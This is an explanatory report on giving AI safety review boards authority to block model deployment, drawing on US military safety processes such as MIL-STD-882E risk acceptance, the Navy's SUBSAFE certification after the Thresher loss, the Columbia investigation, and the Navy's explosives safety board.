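# Giving AI safety review boards the authority to block deployment: lessons from defense safety boards

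## What it means for a safety board to be able to stop a program

A safety review board is a group of specialists that examines a hazardous system before its owner tests it, puts it into service or sells it. Several AI companies now have such boards for their models, and some of these boards can formally delay or prevent a release. Armed forces have used safety boards for much longer. The US Navy created its board for weapons and explosives in 1968, after accidents aboard aircraft carriers, according to *Weapons Systems and Explosives Safety in a Joint Warfighting Environment* (2005), a briefing by the Ordnance Safety & Security Activity, the Navy office that chairs the board.

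Safety boards differ most in what they can do once they find a problem. Some can only advise, while others have authority to stop, which is the power to hold back a test, a fielding or a release until the program meets a stated condition. A board's charter does not always make clear which kind it is, because a rule that looks like a prohibition often only specifies who must sign off before the program can proceed. The American system for buying weapons illustrates this.

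### How a weapon moves from design to fielding

An American weapons program passes through five phases, which *Safety in Systems Engineering Technical Review (SETR) Tutorial* (McKinlay, Rogers and colleagues, 2011) describes for safety engineers. Officials first compare ways of meeting a military need. The program then builds prototypes to find out which technologies work, engineers the full system, produces and deploys it, and supports it in service. Along the way, a preliminary design review normally ends in approval to begin detailed design, and a critical design review checks that the design is complete. A test readiness review comes before testing, and a production readiness review comes before manufacture. The system is fielded when military units begin to use it in operations, but test crews are exposed to its hazards well before that.

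All this is slow and expensive. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, reports in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that the Pentagon plans to spend over $2.4 trillion on its costliest programs and that the average time to deliver a capability has risen above 12 years. Changes also cost more the later they come, which the Ordnance Safety & Security Activity has cited as a reason to bring safety engineers in early. A design hazard that a board finds shortly before fielding is therefore expensive to fix.

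The program manager, the official responsible for a program's cost, schedule and performance, has to pay for that repair. A November 2025 Pentagon memo ties managers' incentive pay to delivery time and mission outcomes, and allows their immediate removal for chronic schedule setbacks, according to GovWin IQ's *Defense Acquisition Transformation Efforts Target Supporting Systems and Processes*. Managers now answer to portfolio acquisition executives, who each run a group of related programs. Breaking Defense (2025) reported from a draft of the memo that the Pentagon would judge these executives heavily on whether they deliver on time. Pete Hegseth, the secretary in charge, said they could act without "months or even years of approval chains", as quoted in *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success* (Lopez, 2026). To a manager, a safety board's review looks like another of these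 approvals.

The reformers have a case for speed. According to The Aerospace Corporation's (2026) summary of the memo, the old incentives rewarded managers for meeting every specification even when that caused long delays. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, published under the administration's new name for the Department of Defense, therefore favors equipment that arrives sooner even if it misses some requirements. GAO has pointed out that each month of delay leaves troops relying longer on aging, less capable equipment. So delay can endanger soldiers too, and a board that stops a program ought to weigh that. But a manager may lose pay or a job over a delay within the year, while a hazard the manager lets through may hurt someone much later, under a successor.

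The reorganization has also reached the Army's materiel release process, in which a board traditionally checked that a system was safe, supportable and suitable before it went to units. In July 2026 the Army gave the release decision to its portfolio acquisition executives to speed up delivery, according to *Army Seeks to Accelerate Capability Delivery With New Materiel Release Policy* (Edwards, 2026). It is still unclear how far the wider shift will go. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, released on December 3, 2026, found the military services hesitant to fully empower their portfolio managers.

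### Rating a hazard under MIL-STD-882E

MIL-STD-882E is the US military's standard method for finding and dealing with hazards in a system, from design to disposal. The basic text is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), and the current version is the U.S. Air Force's lightly updated *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). In the standard, a hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap, meaning an unplanned event that causes death, injury, damage or environmental harm. Risk combines how bad the mishap would be with how likely it is.

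Severity has four categories. A mishap is Catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental harm or a loss of $10 million or more. Critical covers permanent partial disability, injuries that may put at least three people in hospital, or losses from $1 million up to that limit. Marginal begins at one lost work day or $100,000, and anything smaller is Negligible. Probability runs from Frequent, for a mishap likely to occur often in the life of a single item, down to Improbable, generally less than one chance in a million. Engineers find the risk level where the two ratings meet:

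| Severity | Frequent (A) | Probable (B) | Occasional (C) | Remote (D) | Improbable (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | High | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Critical (2) | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium |
| Marginal (3) | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Negligible (4) | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low |

A sixth probability level, Eliminated (F), is for hazards that a design change has removed altogether.

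In an invented example, stray radio energy from a ship's antennas can ignite a rocket motor while a crew loads the rocket onto a helicopter. An ignition could kill someone, so the severity is Catastrophic, category 1. Engineers expect an ignition sometime in the life of an item, so the probability is Occasional, level C. Together these give the code 1C, which means the risk is High.

The level determines who may accept the risk. Risk acceptance is a named official's formal decision to go ahead with a known hazard, and Gill (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, lays out the ranks that the department's acquisition instruction assigned to it. Only the component acquisition executive, the head of acquisition for a whole military service, may accept a High risk. A program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs, may accept a Serious one. Medium and Low risks are for the program manager. (The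 2025 reforms turned program executive offices into the new portfolios. If the middle signature moves with them, it will belong to an official whose own assessment depends heavily on delivery dates.)

If the engineers shield the rocket's firing circuit and tests support a rating of Remote, the hazard becomes 1D, Serious, and the program executive officer can accept the risk. With better shielding and more evidence, the rating might fall to Improbable, making the hazard 1E, Medium, which the program manager can accept alone. The accident would be just as deadly, but the lower estimate of its likelihood would have moved the decision from the top of the service to the person with the most to lose from delay. That gives the manager reason to hope for a low estimate, and the program and its contractor do much of the work of producing it.

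The Department of Defense standard ranks procedures, such as switching off the ship's antennas during loading, last among remedies, after design changes, engineered safety features and warning devices. For Catastrophic and Critical hazards, programs should avoid relying on procedures, training and protective gear alone. The standard defines Remote as unlikely but possible for a single item, but as "unlikely, but can reasonably be expected to occur" for a whole fleet. An official who accepts a 1D risk for a large fleet therefore has to accept that the accident may well happen to someone.

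### What a signature permits

No cell in the table requires a program to stop. A program must not expose people, equipment or the environment to a known hazard until the right official has accepted the risk, so a missing signature holds up testing or fielding. But that official may accept any risk, including a Frequent risk of death. The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". The program must also reduce a risk only as far as cost, schedule and performance allow.

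The user representative has the closest thing to a veto. This representative is a command of equal rank that speaks for the people who will operate the system or work near it during a test, and it must formally concur before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk. *ESOH Risk Management for Fielded Systems*, an Air Force briefing (Forbes, 2015), explains that this is because the users, unlike the acquisition officials, will bear the danger. Gill calls the concurrence a recommendation, which sounds weaker, but her slides describe an official who turns down a risk that the users were ready to take. This suggests that a risk is accepted only if both the official and the users agree to it.

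Even that refusal does not always stop a system already in service. Taken literally, the rule would ground an entire aircraft fleet whenever a program manager found a new High risk, until the acquisition executive signed. Forbes called this an impossible situation, and the Air Force changed its policy in September 2015. Under the new procedure, the manager had 24 hours to notify the acquisition executive and the users' commander. The notification created an interim acceptance of the risk, typically for several days, unless one of them objected. If they declined to accept the risk for longer, each operational commander chose whether to ground the aircraft under their command or accept the risk. The program manager and the acquisition executive could only recommend grounding.

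### From advice to an approval right

Safety boards operate alongside this chain of signatures, and their formal powers vary considerably. An advisory board gives findings and recommendations that the decision-maker can reject. In 2005 the Navy's weapons board was close to purely advisory, at least on paper. According to the Ordnance Safety & Security Activity, it concurred or did not concur with a design and made recommendations, and the program manager replied with the actions taken or planned.

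A required report is a somewhat stronger instrument. The decision-maker must receive the board's report before deciding, but may go ahead whatever its findings. This ensures an independent review and leaves a record. With certification, the board can also withhold the document. According to the same 2005 account, the Air Force's board for nonnuclear munitions approved live flight tests and certified munitions for operational use. The Army's fuze board certified fuze designs, and its approval went into the papers for the official deciding whether the program could enter its next phase. An approval right is the strongest instrument, because a decision cannot take effect without the board's consent.

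The formal label can still mislead, because many systems allow waivers, which are written permissions to proceed without meeting a requirement. According to the Navy briefing, Army helicopter crews aboard the carrier Eisenhower in 1994 were not authorized to use a procedure called hot tube loading of 2.75-inch rockets. In the fall of 2001, when Army special operations forces were aboard the Kitty Hawk for the war in Afghanistan, crews received a waiver for the same procedure. The waiver may have been sensible, but anyone who read only the rule would have thought the practice was forbidden.

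An override is a decision to proceed against a board's finding or to bypass its review. A board with an approval right that its superiors routinely override may have less influence than an advisory board whose advice a senior official can reject only in writing.

### Four questions to ask of any board

A board's actual power therefore depends on several arrangements around it, which can be identified by asking the same four questions of a navy, a ministry or a company.

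A safety board's independence depends partly on its reporting line, the chain of people who appoint, pay, assess and can dismiss its reviewers. If that line runs through the program manager, a reviewer who causes a delay takes a personal risk. Defense organizations often address this by giving an engineer or office outside the program technical authority, which is the power to set technical requirements and the sole power to approve departures from them. The Navy's submarine safety program is built on technical authority. Independence can still be partial. McKinlay and colleagues note that the leaders of the Navy's technical reviews came from outside the program office but usually from inside the same systems command.

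Some rules make a program wait until the board signs. Under the Air Force's 2015 procedure, the interim acceptance stood unless somebody objected, so the program could proceed if nobody did. Two boards with identical powers on paper can behave very differently if one has to act to stop a program and the other only has to withhold consent.

Someone can overrule almost any board, so it matters who that is and what record the decision leaves. An official who overrules a board in conversation leaves no written record. MIL-STD-882E requires the program to enter each risk acceptance in a hazard tracking system, and the government keeps the supporting documents for the life of the system, so an investigator can find out years later who accepted a risk and what that person knew.

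Finally, the board needs evidence, such as test data and hazard reports, and it needs to know when a decision is coming. McKinlay and colleagues describe technical reviews that a senior engineer chairs when the program manager requests them, which gives the program manager some control over whether a review happens. Even a board that must approve fielding can miss the decision that mattered if managers settled the design two years earlier or began using the system under another name.

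### How an AI company decides on a release

An AI company's decision follows a broadly similar path. The company trains a model by using large amounts of data to set its weights, the numerical values that govern its behavior. Staff then test what the model can do, especially whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. They compare the results with the company's safety framework, a published policy that sets out which safeguards each capability requires and who decides. If the model reaches one of the framework's thresholds, engineers add protections against misuse and tighten security to prevent thieves from copying the weights. An executive or a committee then signs off, and the company launches the model. The last steps differ from company to company.

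Twelve companies had published frontier AI safety policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Nine of the policies included conditions for halting a planned deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development. All twelve included some form of accountability, such as oversight by a board or an outside party.

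Like the Pentagon's risk table, a capability threshold ties a finding to a required response. But a weapons program needs formal approval under department policy to use its own version of the table, whereas an AI company writes its own thresholds, and all twelve frameworks provide for later changes. None of the nine common elements that METR lists gives the people who would bear the risk a right of refusal like the user representative's.

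"Deployment" also covers two different events. External release makes a model available to customers or the public. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not it is later released. Engineers might use a new model to write code or run experiments before the launch review has finished or even begun. Several of the dangers in the frameworks do not depend on customers. Thieves can steal the weights of an unreleased model, and a model can speed up AI research from inside the laboratory. OpenAI's framework, as quoted by METR, requires safeguards during development for its highest level of capability, regardless of plans for release.

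The defense standard treats tests, demonstrations and fielding as separate events. Each exposes people to risk under different conditions, so a program may need a new risk acceptance for each. An AI company could likewise require a separate review and signature for internal deployment. If its board can block only launches, staff may have been working with the model for some time before the board can first refuse.

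## The US Navy's submarine safety program

The nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank on April 10, 1963, during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the northeastern coast of the United States. All 129 people aboard died, 17 of them civilians. Within two months the Navy set up a submarine safety program, SUBSAFE. The program is a working example of an approval right, because a new or overhauled submarine cannot start sea trials until several separate offices agree that it is fit to go.

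### The loss of Thresher

The Navy does not know exactly why Thresher sank. Its best account is in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003), congressional testimony by the officer then responsible for SUBSAFE's technical requirements. Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints, sealed with a melted silver alloy, that were exposed to full sea pressure during a dive. During the submarine's last stay in a shipyard, workers checked 145 of them with ultrasonic testing, then a new technique, on a "not-to-delay" basis, meaning that they inspected only as many joints as they could without holding up the ship. About 20 of the 145 joints, or 14 percent, were substandard.

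If the other joints were in similar condition, Thresher went to sea with more than 400 bad ones. The Navy believes at least one of them failed and flooded the engine room, where the crew could not reach the equipment needed to stop the water. Salt spray then short-circuited electrical components, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. As a last resort, the crew tried to surface by forcing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air system probably froze in the piping and restricted the airflow.

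The shipyard therefore had a warning before Thresher sailed. The 145 joints may not have been typical of the rest, but finding one bad joint in seven was reason enough to check more. In Sullivan's account, nothing made that result a reason to keep the boat in port, and the schedule had already limited how much anyone could find out.

The Navy immediately restricted the depth to which all its submarines could dive. A court of inquiry made 166 findings of fact, and the investigations found deficient specifications, shipbuilding, maintenance and operating procedures, so the case for reform did not depend on the theory about the joints. The Navy issued SUBSAFE's certification rules in December 1963, changed them 37 times over the next 11 years and collected them in a manual in 1974. The depth restriction gave the new rules force, because each existing submarine had to keep to limits on depth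 and maneuvers until it passed an independent recertification, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). That report investigated the loss of a space shuttle and used SUBSAFE as a model.

### How a submarine earns certification

SUBSAFE aims to keep seawater out of the submarine and to make sure the submarine can recover if water gets in. These aims correspond to the two things that went wrong aboard Thresher. The Navy draws a boundary around the structures, systems and components critical to those aims, such as the pressure hull, the seawater piping and the emergency ballast system, and maps it in a set of books for each class of submarine. Other safety programs cover fire, weapons and the reactor, and SUBSAFE does not try to ensure that a submarine can carry out its mission. Because the scope is narrow, a welder or an engineer can find out whether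 a particular job falls under the rules.

Inside the boundary, SUBSAFE mainly works by checking whether a joint meets a fixed requirement, rather than by estimating risk as MIL-STD-882E does. This leaves less room for optimistic estimates. The approach works because the Navy has learned what to require from building many generations of similar submarines. For other general hazards in new designs, such as electrical shock, the Navy used an earlier edition of MIL-STD-882.

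Objective quality evidence is the Navy's term for proof that a part meets its requirement. In a report on the submarine program prepared with the Navy's help, NASA (2002) defined it as any statement of fact about quality "based on verifiable observations, measurements, or tests". Typical examples are weld records, pressure test results and the signature of the worker who did the job. An experienced foreman's assurance that a weld is good does not count. Sullivan testified that without such evidence there is no basis for certification, "no matter who did the work or ...".

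For a new submarine, the process starts with a construction contract that binds the shipbuilder to the requirements. Workers record and sign for their work, and independent reviewers check the records. The shipbuilder then states formally that it has complied, and so does the Navy office that supervises the yard. That office also audits sections of the submarine as the yard completes them. Later, a headquarters team examines a sample of the work and traces selected critical components through their records. The team's final audit usually comes four to six weeks before the "fast cruise", a rehearsal in which the crew operates the submarine at the pier as if it were at sea. Auditors record each discrepancy on a card, and the yard must resolve certain discrepancies before the fast cruise can begin.

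The program manager works through a formal checklist of documents. Once the technical and safety offices have approved the documents, the program manager presents them to a certifying official and attests that the submarine is in satisfactory condition. Representatives of both offices must attend and agree. The official's approval covers only sea trials, in which the crew tests the submarine's limits in small steps. A second review after the trials determines whether the submarine may operate without restrictions.

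A submarine then has to stay certified through decades of repairs. If a yard replaces a seawater valve, for example, the people who authorize the work, carry it out and certify it must all sign off, and an independent reviewer checks the paperwork before the yard can close the job. Certain parts also need inspection at set intervals. If a crew or yard misses an inspection, the Navy can forbid the submarine to submerge unless headquarters grants a waiver.

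Headquarters oversaw short repairs less directly. In 2002, its safety office had to audit any yard period longer than six months. For shorter periods, the yard's own quality staff and the fleet command audited the work, and headquarters reviewed how well this arrangement was working when it next audited the yard.

### Who can stop a submarine

Four parties take part in the final decision. As of 2003 they divided the work like this:

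| Party | Main responsibility | Part in certification |
|---|---|---|
| Program manager | Cost, schedule and performance, and compliance with the safety requirements | Presents the evidence and attests to it |
| Technical authority | The technical requirements | Rules on departures from them and must concur |
| Submarine Safety and Quality Assurance Office | Audits of the work and of the organizations doing it | Must concur |
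| Certifying official | Building new submarines, or supporting those in service | Gives final approval |

According to Sullivan, any participant can stop the process until the others have dealt with an issue. Before approving, the certifying official must verify that everyone concurs and must discuss and resolve any dissenting opinions. For a submarine coming out of a long overhaul, NASA listed a wider group that had to concur before the fast cruise: the squadron, the ship, the shipyard, the program manager, the technical and safety offices, and the head of the submarine directorate. Because a missing agreement holds up the submarine, a worried engineer does not have to persuade an admiral to intervene.

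However, the side that builds and supports submarines gives the final signature. In 2003, the official who certified new boats was the program executive officer for submarines, who was responsible for acquiring them. The safety office could block certification but could not grant it. This arrangement makes an official who also answers for the program responsible for the decision to go to sea, but prevents that official from acting alone.

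Program managers cannot waive a SUBSAFE requirement themselves. They must request a waiver from the technical authority, an engineering directorate of the Naval Sea Systems Command, which designs, buys and maintains the Navy's ships. They also need the safety office's approval to adapt a requirement to a particular project. The engineers who decide whether to allow a departure from a requirement hold formal warrants for their specialties, and they must identify the risks and answer for their decisions. By contrast, the program office for the V-22 Osprey, a tiltrotor aircraft, ran its own risk process.

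NASA's team reported that the submarine program made "minimal use of waivers", but gave no count. It also found that headquarters had delegated some decisions to shipyards and supervising offices, within written limits, partly to cope with staff cuts. Delegation saves time on trivial defects, but it also moves decisions closer to people who have delivery dates to meet, so its safety depends heavily on how strict the limits are.

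The people who sign off on safety also need to hear about problems. At Portsmouth Naval Shipyard in Maine, managers investigated quality problems within a day or two, starting with statements from the workers involved. The union agreement barred managers from using the results to discipline a worker. The yard did not punish honest mistakes, but a worker who failed to report one could face discipline.

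The offices were less separate than they appear in the table. On the 2002 organization chart, the program executive officer reported to an assistant secretary of the Navy, while the safety office reported through the submarine directorate and the head of the systems command to the Navy's top admiral. But the same rear admiral, Phil Davis, was both program executive officer and head of the submarine directorate, so the safety office's immediate superior was also responsible for delivering new submarines. Program managers for submarines already in service also worked under Davis, yet NASA's report described the safety office as independent of them. The technical authority was more independent, because its director was a different admiral in a different directorate.

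### How much of the record SUBSAFE can claim

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, an average of one every three years. In the 40 years between the loss of Thresher and Sullivan's testimony it lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard and was not SUBSAFE certified. As of the testimony, the Navy had never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine. A short account in MIT's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* calls the program "wildly successful" based on this kind of comparison.

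At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 submarines in those 40 years, so luck is a poor explanation for the difference. But SUBSAFE was not the only change. The earlier period includes two world wars and many years of conventionally powered boats, while most submarines in the later period were nuclear, with better designs and crews trained to run them. An average over 48 years can also hide an improvement already under way by 1963, and some of the 16 boats may have sunk for reasons that SUBSAFE does not address. A fairer test would compare losses from flooding alone, for each year a submarine spent at sea, before and after 1963, but Sullivan's totals do not allow that.

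The loss of Scorpion, the one submarine that sank, is little help in judging whether certification works. Scorpion was not certified, but Sullivan testified that the evidence pointed to causes that SUBSAFE would not have prevented. If he was right, its loss cannot show that certification saved the other submarines.

A better argument for the program is how it would handle a case like Thresher's. A yard that checked 145 joints out of 3,000 and found 20 bad ones would now lack the evidence for certification, and at least two offices outside the program could refuse to let the boat sail. SUBSAFE has probably prevented some losses, though nobody can say how many. The loss record is also a poor guide to whether the program is working well at any given time, because no certified submarine sank during two long periods when the program's controls were failing.

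### The decline of the 1980s

In 1984, two decades after Thresher, the Naval Sea Systems Command ordered an evaluation of the whole program to check whether people were still following it strictly. In September 1985 it created the Submarine Safety and Quality Assurance Office to strengthen reviews and enforcement. The Navy had audited its shipyards since 1963, but the new office was a separate organization within the undersea warfare directorate. Its auditors found discrepancies inside the SUBSAFE boundary, and a series of incidents and component breakdowns raised further doubts about the quality of the work.

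The Navy's chief engineer then appointed a group of senior submarine specialists to visit the work sites. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 added urgency. The reviews, which lasted until 1988, found complacency encouraged by past success and a lax attitude toward keeping submarines in their approved configuration. Sullivan said staff had begun to treat standards as goals rather than hard requirements.

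SUBSAFE kept its manual, audits and required signatures throughout this decline, but the people applying them had become less strict, and a clean safety record had made that easier. To its credit, the Navy looked for problems in 1984 without waiting for another submarine to sink. It concluded, among other things, that safety organizations need enough authority and freedom from outside pressure. Its annual training now includes a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, so that people who never knew anyone aboard Thresher understand what the paperwork is meant to prevent.

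### The falsified steel tests

The second failure lasted much longer. From 1985 through 2017, Elaine Thomas, the director of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified the results of strength and toughness tests on about half the steel the foundry made for the Navy, according to Peninsula Daily News' *Metallurgist gets 2.5 years for faking tests on sub parts* (2022). The tests were meant to show that the metal would hold in a collision or under other severe stress. The Justice Department counted more than 200 productions of steel with false results. Shipbuilders used the foundry's castings in submarine hulls, and Bradken, which had owned the foundry since 2008, was the Navy's leading supplier of such castings.

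Johnson (2020) reported for the Associated Press that Bradken learned of the falsification in 2017 and later paid $10.9 million as part of an agreement with prosecutors. Thomas pleaded guilty and was sentenced in February 2022 to two and a half years in prison and a $50,000 fine. By then the Navy had spent nearly $14 million assessing the parts and the risk to 30 submarines, Johnson reported in *Metallurgist gets 2.5 years for faking tests on sub parts*. Prosecutors did not allege that any part had failed, but Johnson noted in *Metallurgist admits faking steel-test results for Navy subs* that the Navy faced extra costs and maintenance to keep the boats seaworthy.

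The falsification began in the year the Navy created its independent safety office and continued through 32 years of audits. This exposes a weakness in any approval that relies on documents. If a laboratory falsifies a test result, every later reviewer can do the job properly and still approve bad steel. In 2002, NASA's team noted with approval that several layers of quality checks reached into the supply chain of Electric Boat, one of the two companies that build the submarines. By then, Thomas had been faking results for about 17 years at the Tacoma foundry, which supplied Electric Boat.

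A buyer can reduce this danger by testing some samples independently, although toughness tests take time and money and generally destroy the sample. Good records still help after a fraud. The Navy keeps its quality evidence for the life of each submarine, which presumably made it easier to trace the suspect castings.

### Why the Columbia investigators looked to the Navy

NASA began studying SUBSAFE in August 2002 through an exchange with the Navy. The first report, dated December 20, described how the Navy prevented program managers from controlling its technical requirements. At NASA, each program manager had full authority over engineering and set technical requirements under broad policies. Six weeks after the report, on February 1, 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had struck the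 wing during launch.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's organization had as much to do with the accident as the foam. The shuttle program controlled the schedule, budget, safety work, technical requirements and waivers. It had 3,233 waivers on file for components whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and more than 36 percent of these waivers had not been reviewed in at least ten years. The design requirements prohibited debris from hitting the shuttle's delicate heat protection. Waivers allowed flights to continue without a fix, according to the background paper in the House Committee on Science's *NASA's Response to the Columbia Report* (2003), the record of a September hearing.

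The board chose SUBSAFE as one of three models because the Navy had separated these powers. The other two were the Navy's nuclear reactor program and The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently verifies Air Force rockets before launch. The board credited the Navy with clear requirements, few waivers and a separate organization to check compliance. It also judged SUBSAFE relatively immune to budget pressure. NASA had explained why in its 2002 report: "no certification, no submarine". A manager who cuts the safety office's budget still cannot get a submarine delivered without certification.

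The evidence behind the comparison was limited. Much of it came from the Navy, whose submarine staff had reviewed NASA's report and suggested wording, and nobody outside the foundry yet knew about the steel. The board gave failure rates for only one of its three models. Air Force launches that The Aerospace Corporation verified failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. The case for separating the powers rests more on how the shuttle program had used its combined authority than on statistics from other programs.

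The board recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority for the shuttle. It would set technical standards, have sole authority to grant waivers, decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify launch readiness. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The board also recommended giving the headquarters safety office its own funding and direct command of the shuttle program's safety staff. The Navy keeps ownership of the requirements separate from compliance audits, whereas the proposed authority would have both written the standards and verified launch readiness.

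An earlier task force had proposed giving an independent safety office one of "three keys" needed to certify a launch, with NASA and its main contractor holding the others. The Columbia board did not think this was a perfect solution, but it agreed that an independent body should be able to shut down launch preparations. A refusal on launch day comes late in the process, whereas the power to grant or refuse waivers would have let engineers confront the foam problem years earlier, when a refusal would have been much less disruptive.

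### What NASA accepted and resisted

NASA had received similar advice after the Challenger accident, when a presidential commission called for a safety office with direct authority across the agency and independence from its programs. NASA created a headquarters safety office in July 1986 but did not give it that authority, and safety staff elsewhere still depended on the programs for money. Congressional auditors objected in 1990. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the same problems remained in 2003.

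This time NASA said that it accepted the board's findings and would comply with every recommendation, but its first plan, released on September 8, 2003, included little about how it would create the technical authority. The agency had opened a new safety center at its Langley laboratory in Virginia that July. It at first described the center as consistent with the board's thinking, then withdrew that description when the board publicly disagreed. NASA also promised to review all of the shuttle's more than 3,000 waivers by January, which went further than the board had asked, but it assigned the review to the shuttle program, which had created the waivers.

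NASA was most reluctant to give anyone outside the agency a veto. After the Challenger accident, a team from the National Academy of Sciences could reject NASA's technical fixes, and it rejected the first two redesigns of the faulty rocket joint. The House Committee on Science noted that the academy offered a similar service in 2003 and that NASA apparently declined. A task group led by two former astronauts would assess NASA's progress, but it could apparently only advise. Sean O'Keefe, NASA's administrator, feared that requiring outside approval would make it less clear that NASA's own managers were accountable for safety.

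That concern deserves some weight, because managers may check less carefully if they expect someone else to catch their mistakes. SUBSAFE partly addresses it by requiring the program manager to attest personally to the submarine's condition. The offices that must concur also take on responsibility, but this doesn't reduce the manager's. Those offices are all inside the Navy, so O'Keefe's objection to outsiders was no reason to delay an independent authority within NASA.

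At a hearing in October 2003, the committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, said NASA's initial ideas for reorganizing fell "significantly short of the mark", according to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*. The hearing followed a dispute over whether NASA should have sent a crew to the International Space Station. Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who had led the Columbia board, said the system had not dealt with the problem on its own. He warned against relying on top managers to step in once cost and schedule pressure returned, and wanted a routine process for raising such issues. Closer cooperation with the Navy was easier to arrange, and in December NASA and the Navy agreed to take part in each other's engineering investigations (NASA, 2003).

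The board had also given up some leverage. It required NASA to have a detailed plan for reorganization, the most important organizational change, before flights resumed, but allowed the agency to carry it out afterward. Waiting for NASA to reorganize would have grounded the shuttle for years. Still, in 1963 the Navy had kept its submarines under depth limits until each one was recertified.

### Staffing and schedule pressure up to 2026

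SUBSAFE also depends on engineers who know enough to refuse to sign off. Submarine construction fell from five boats a year to one every two years in the early 1990s, and by 1998 the Naval Sea Systems Command was losing about 750 engineers a year. It had hired about 1,000 by 2002, for a net gain of 300. Even so, Sullivan told Congress that further cuts raised doubts about whether the command could soon provide adequate technical support and oversight.

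Schedule pressure has since become severe. In June 2025 John Phelan, the Navy's civilian head, told Congress that "all of our programs are a mess" and that the best performer was six months late and 57 percent over budget (Burgess, 2025). The Navy has also divided the job of the official who gave the final signature for new submarines in 2003. By April 2025 it had one program executive officer for attack submarines and another for strategic submarines, which carry nuclear missiles, according to the job titles in *The State of Nuclear Shipbuilding* (Moton, Rucker and colleagues, 2025).

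If the Pentagon's new portfolio executives, who have incentives to deliver on time, gain the authority to certify new submarines, the person giving final approval will have a stronger personal reason to hurry than in 2003. The technical authority and the safety office could still block certification, as long as the reorganization keeps their consent mandatory and does not put them under the same executives.

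## Two US Navy boards whose findings can be waived

A submarine cannot begin sea trials until the SUBSAFE offices agree. The Navy gives two other boards less power. The Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board reviews weapons before crews test them aboard ships or aircraft, and the Board of Inspection and Survey inspects new ships before the Navy accepts them. A program has to go through these reviews, but officials outside the boards can let it proceed without fixing the problems the boards find.

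### The carrier fires

On October 26, 1966, a magnesium flare ignited aboard the aircraft carrier Oriskany. A sailor threw it back into the locker with the other flares instead of overboard. The fire spread through five decks and killed 44 people, according to a 2011 conference briefing by Gabriel Soto, a fuze specialist at a Navy weapons laboratory.

Nine months later, on July 29, 1967, the carrier Forrestal was about to launch its second air strike of the day off Vietnam. *The Impact of the USS Forrestal’s 1967 Fire on United States Navy* (Stewart, 2004) describes 27 armed and fully fueled aircraft crowded on the flight deck, with several tons of bombs beside them on wooden pallets. A rocket fired accidentally from one aircraft and tore open the fuel tank of another. Wind spread the burning fuel across the deck, and the first bomb exploded about 90 seconds later. The fire killed 134 sailors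 and injured 161, and repairs took about two years. Soto adds that two teams had each bypassed a safety device, believing that the other device would still prevent a launch. In effect, each team had waived a safety requirement without knowing that the other had done the same.

*Department of the Navy Risk Management Program for the Safe Manufacture, Storage* (Kratovil, 1998), a paper by the head of the Navy's explosives safety office, reports that until then weapon safety had mainly been left to the manufacturer and the official buying the weapon, with little formal analysis or testing. The Forrestal investigators recommended an independent board, which the Navy set up in 1968. It first met on May 22 of that year to review the exploder for a new torpedo.

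A third fire, aboard the carrier Enterprise, happened in January 1969, after the board was created, though accounts of the board's origins often include it. Exhaust from an aircraft engine starter heated a pod of Zuni rockets, the type that had set off the Forrestal fire, until a warhead exploded. The fire killed 28 people. The board mainly reviewed new and modified weapons, but the Navy still had large stocks of older ones.

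Gaps in testing persisted for years. In late 1983 and early 1984, a small group assessed how Navy munitions would react to fire, bullets and nearby explosions. For many weapons, nobody had ever run the critical tests, according to a participant's history, *CNO Executive Board (CEB) briefing on the sensitivity of Navy munitions*. Starting a dedicated program for less sensitive munitions took a decision by the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's top officer. When someone at the briefing worried about the expense, the chief replied that buying two or three fewer airplanes would cover it. It is unclear from the history whether the safety board had missed the gaps or had reported them without result.

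### How the explosives board reviews a weapon

The board belongs to an ordnance safety office within the Naval Sea Systems Command, which answers to the Chief of Naval Operations. The board is therefore outside any single program, but inside the organization that buys the Navy's ships, which wants programs to succeed. The safety office provides the chair. Other members include representatives of the commands that buy equipment, the Marine Corps, the fleet, the Naval Safety Center and a bomb disposal unit. The charter bars members from having any responsibility for the design, production or use of the system under review.

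Kratovil describes an ideal program with four reviews. The first comes early in research and development, and others come before shipboard testing and before the technical and operational evaluations. Production starts only after the program has completed them. By 2005 the Ordnance Safety & Security Activity also listed upgrades, deployment and accidents among the events that should prompt the board to review a weapon. In the late 1990s the board held about 55 formal reviews a year and informally helped many more programs.

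The program office has to request each review and supplies all the data. Its presenter gets two hours, including questions, while a court reporter transcribes the session. Two hours is short for a complicated missile, so since the late 1980s specialist panels have done much of the detailed work. One covers software and another covers fuzes and ignition systems. According to Soto, the fuze panel needs the program's data 21 days ahead, spends up to six hours on review and discussion, and then meets privately for two hours or more. It tells the program its draft findings that day, but they become final only when the full board accepts them.

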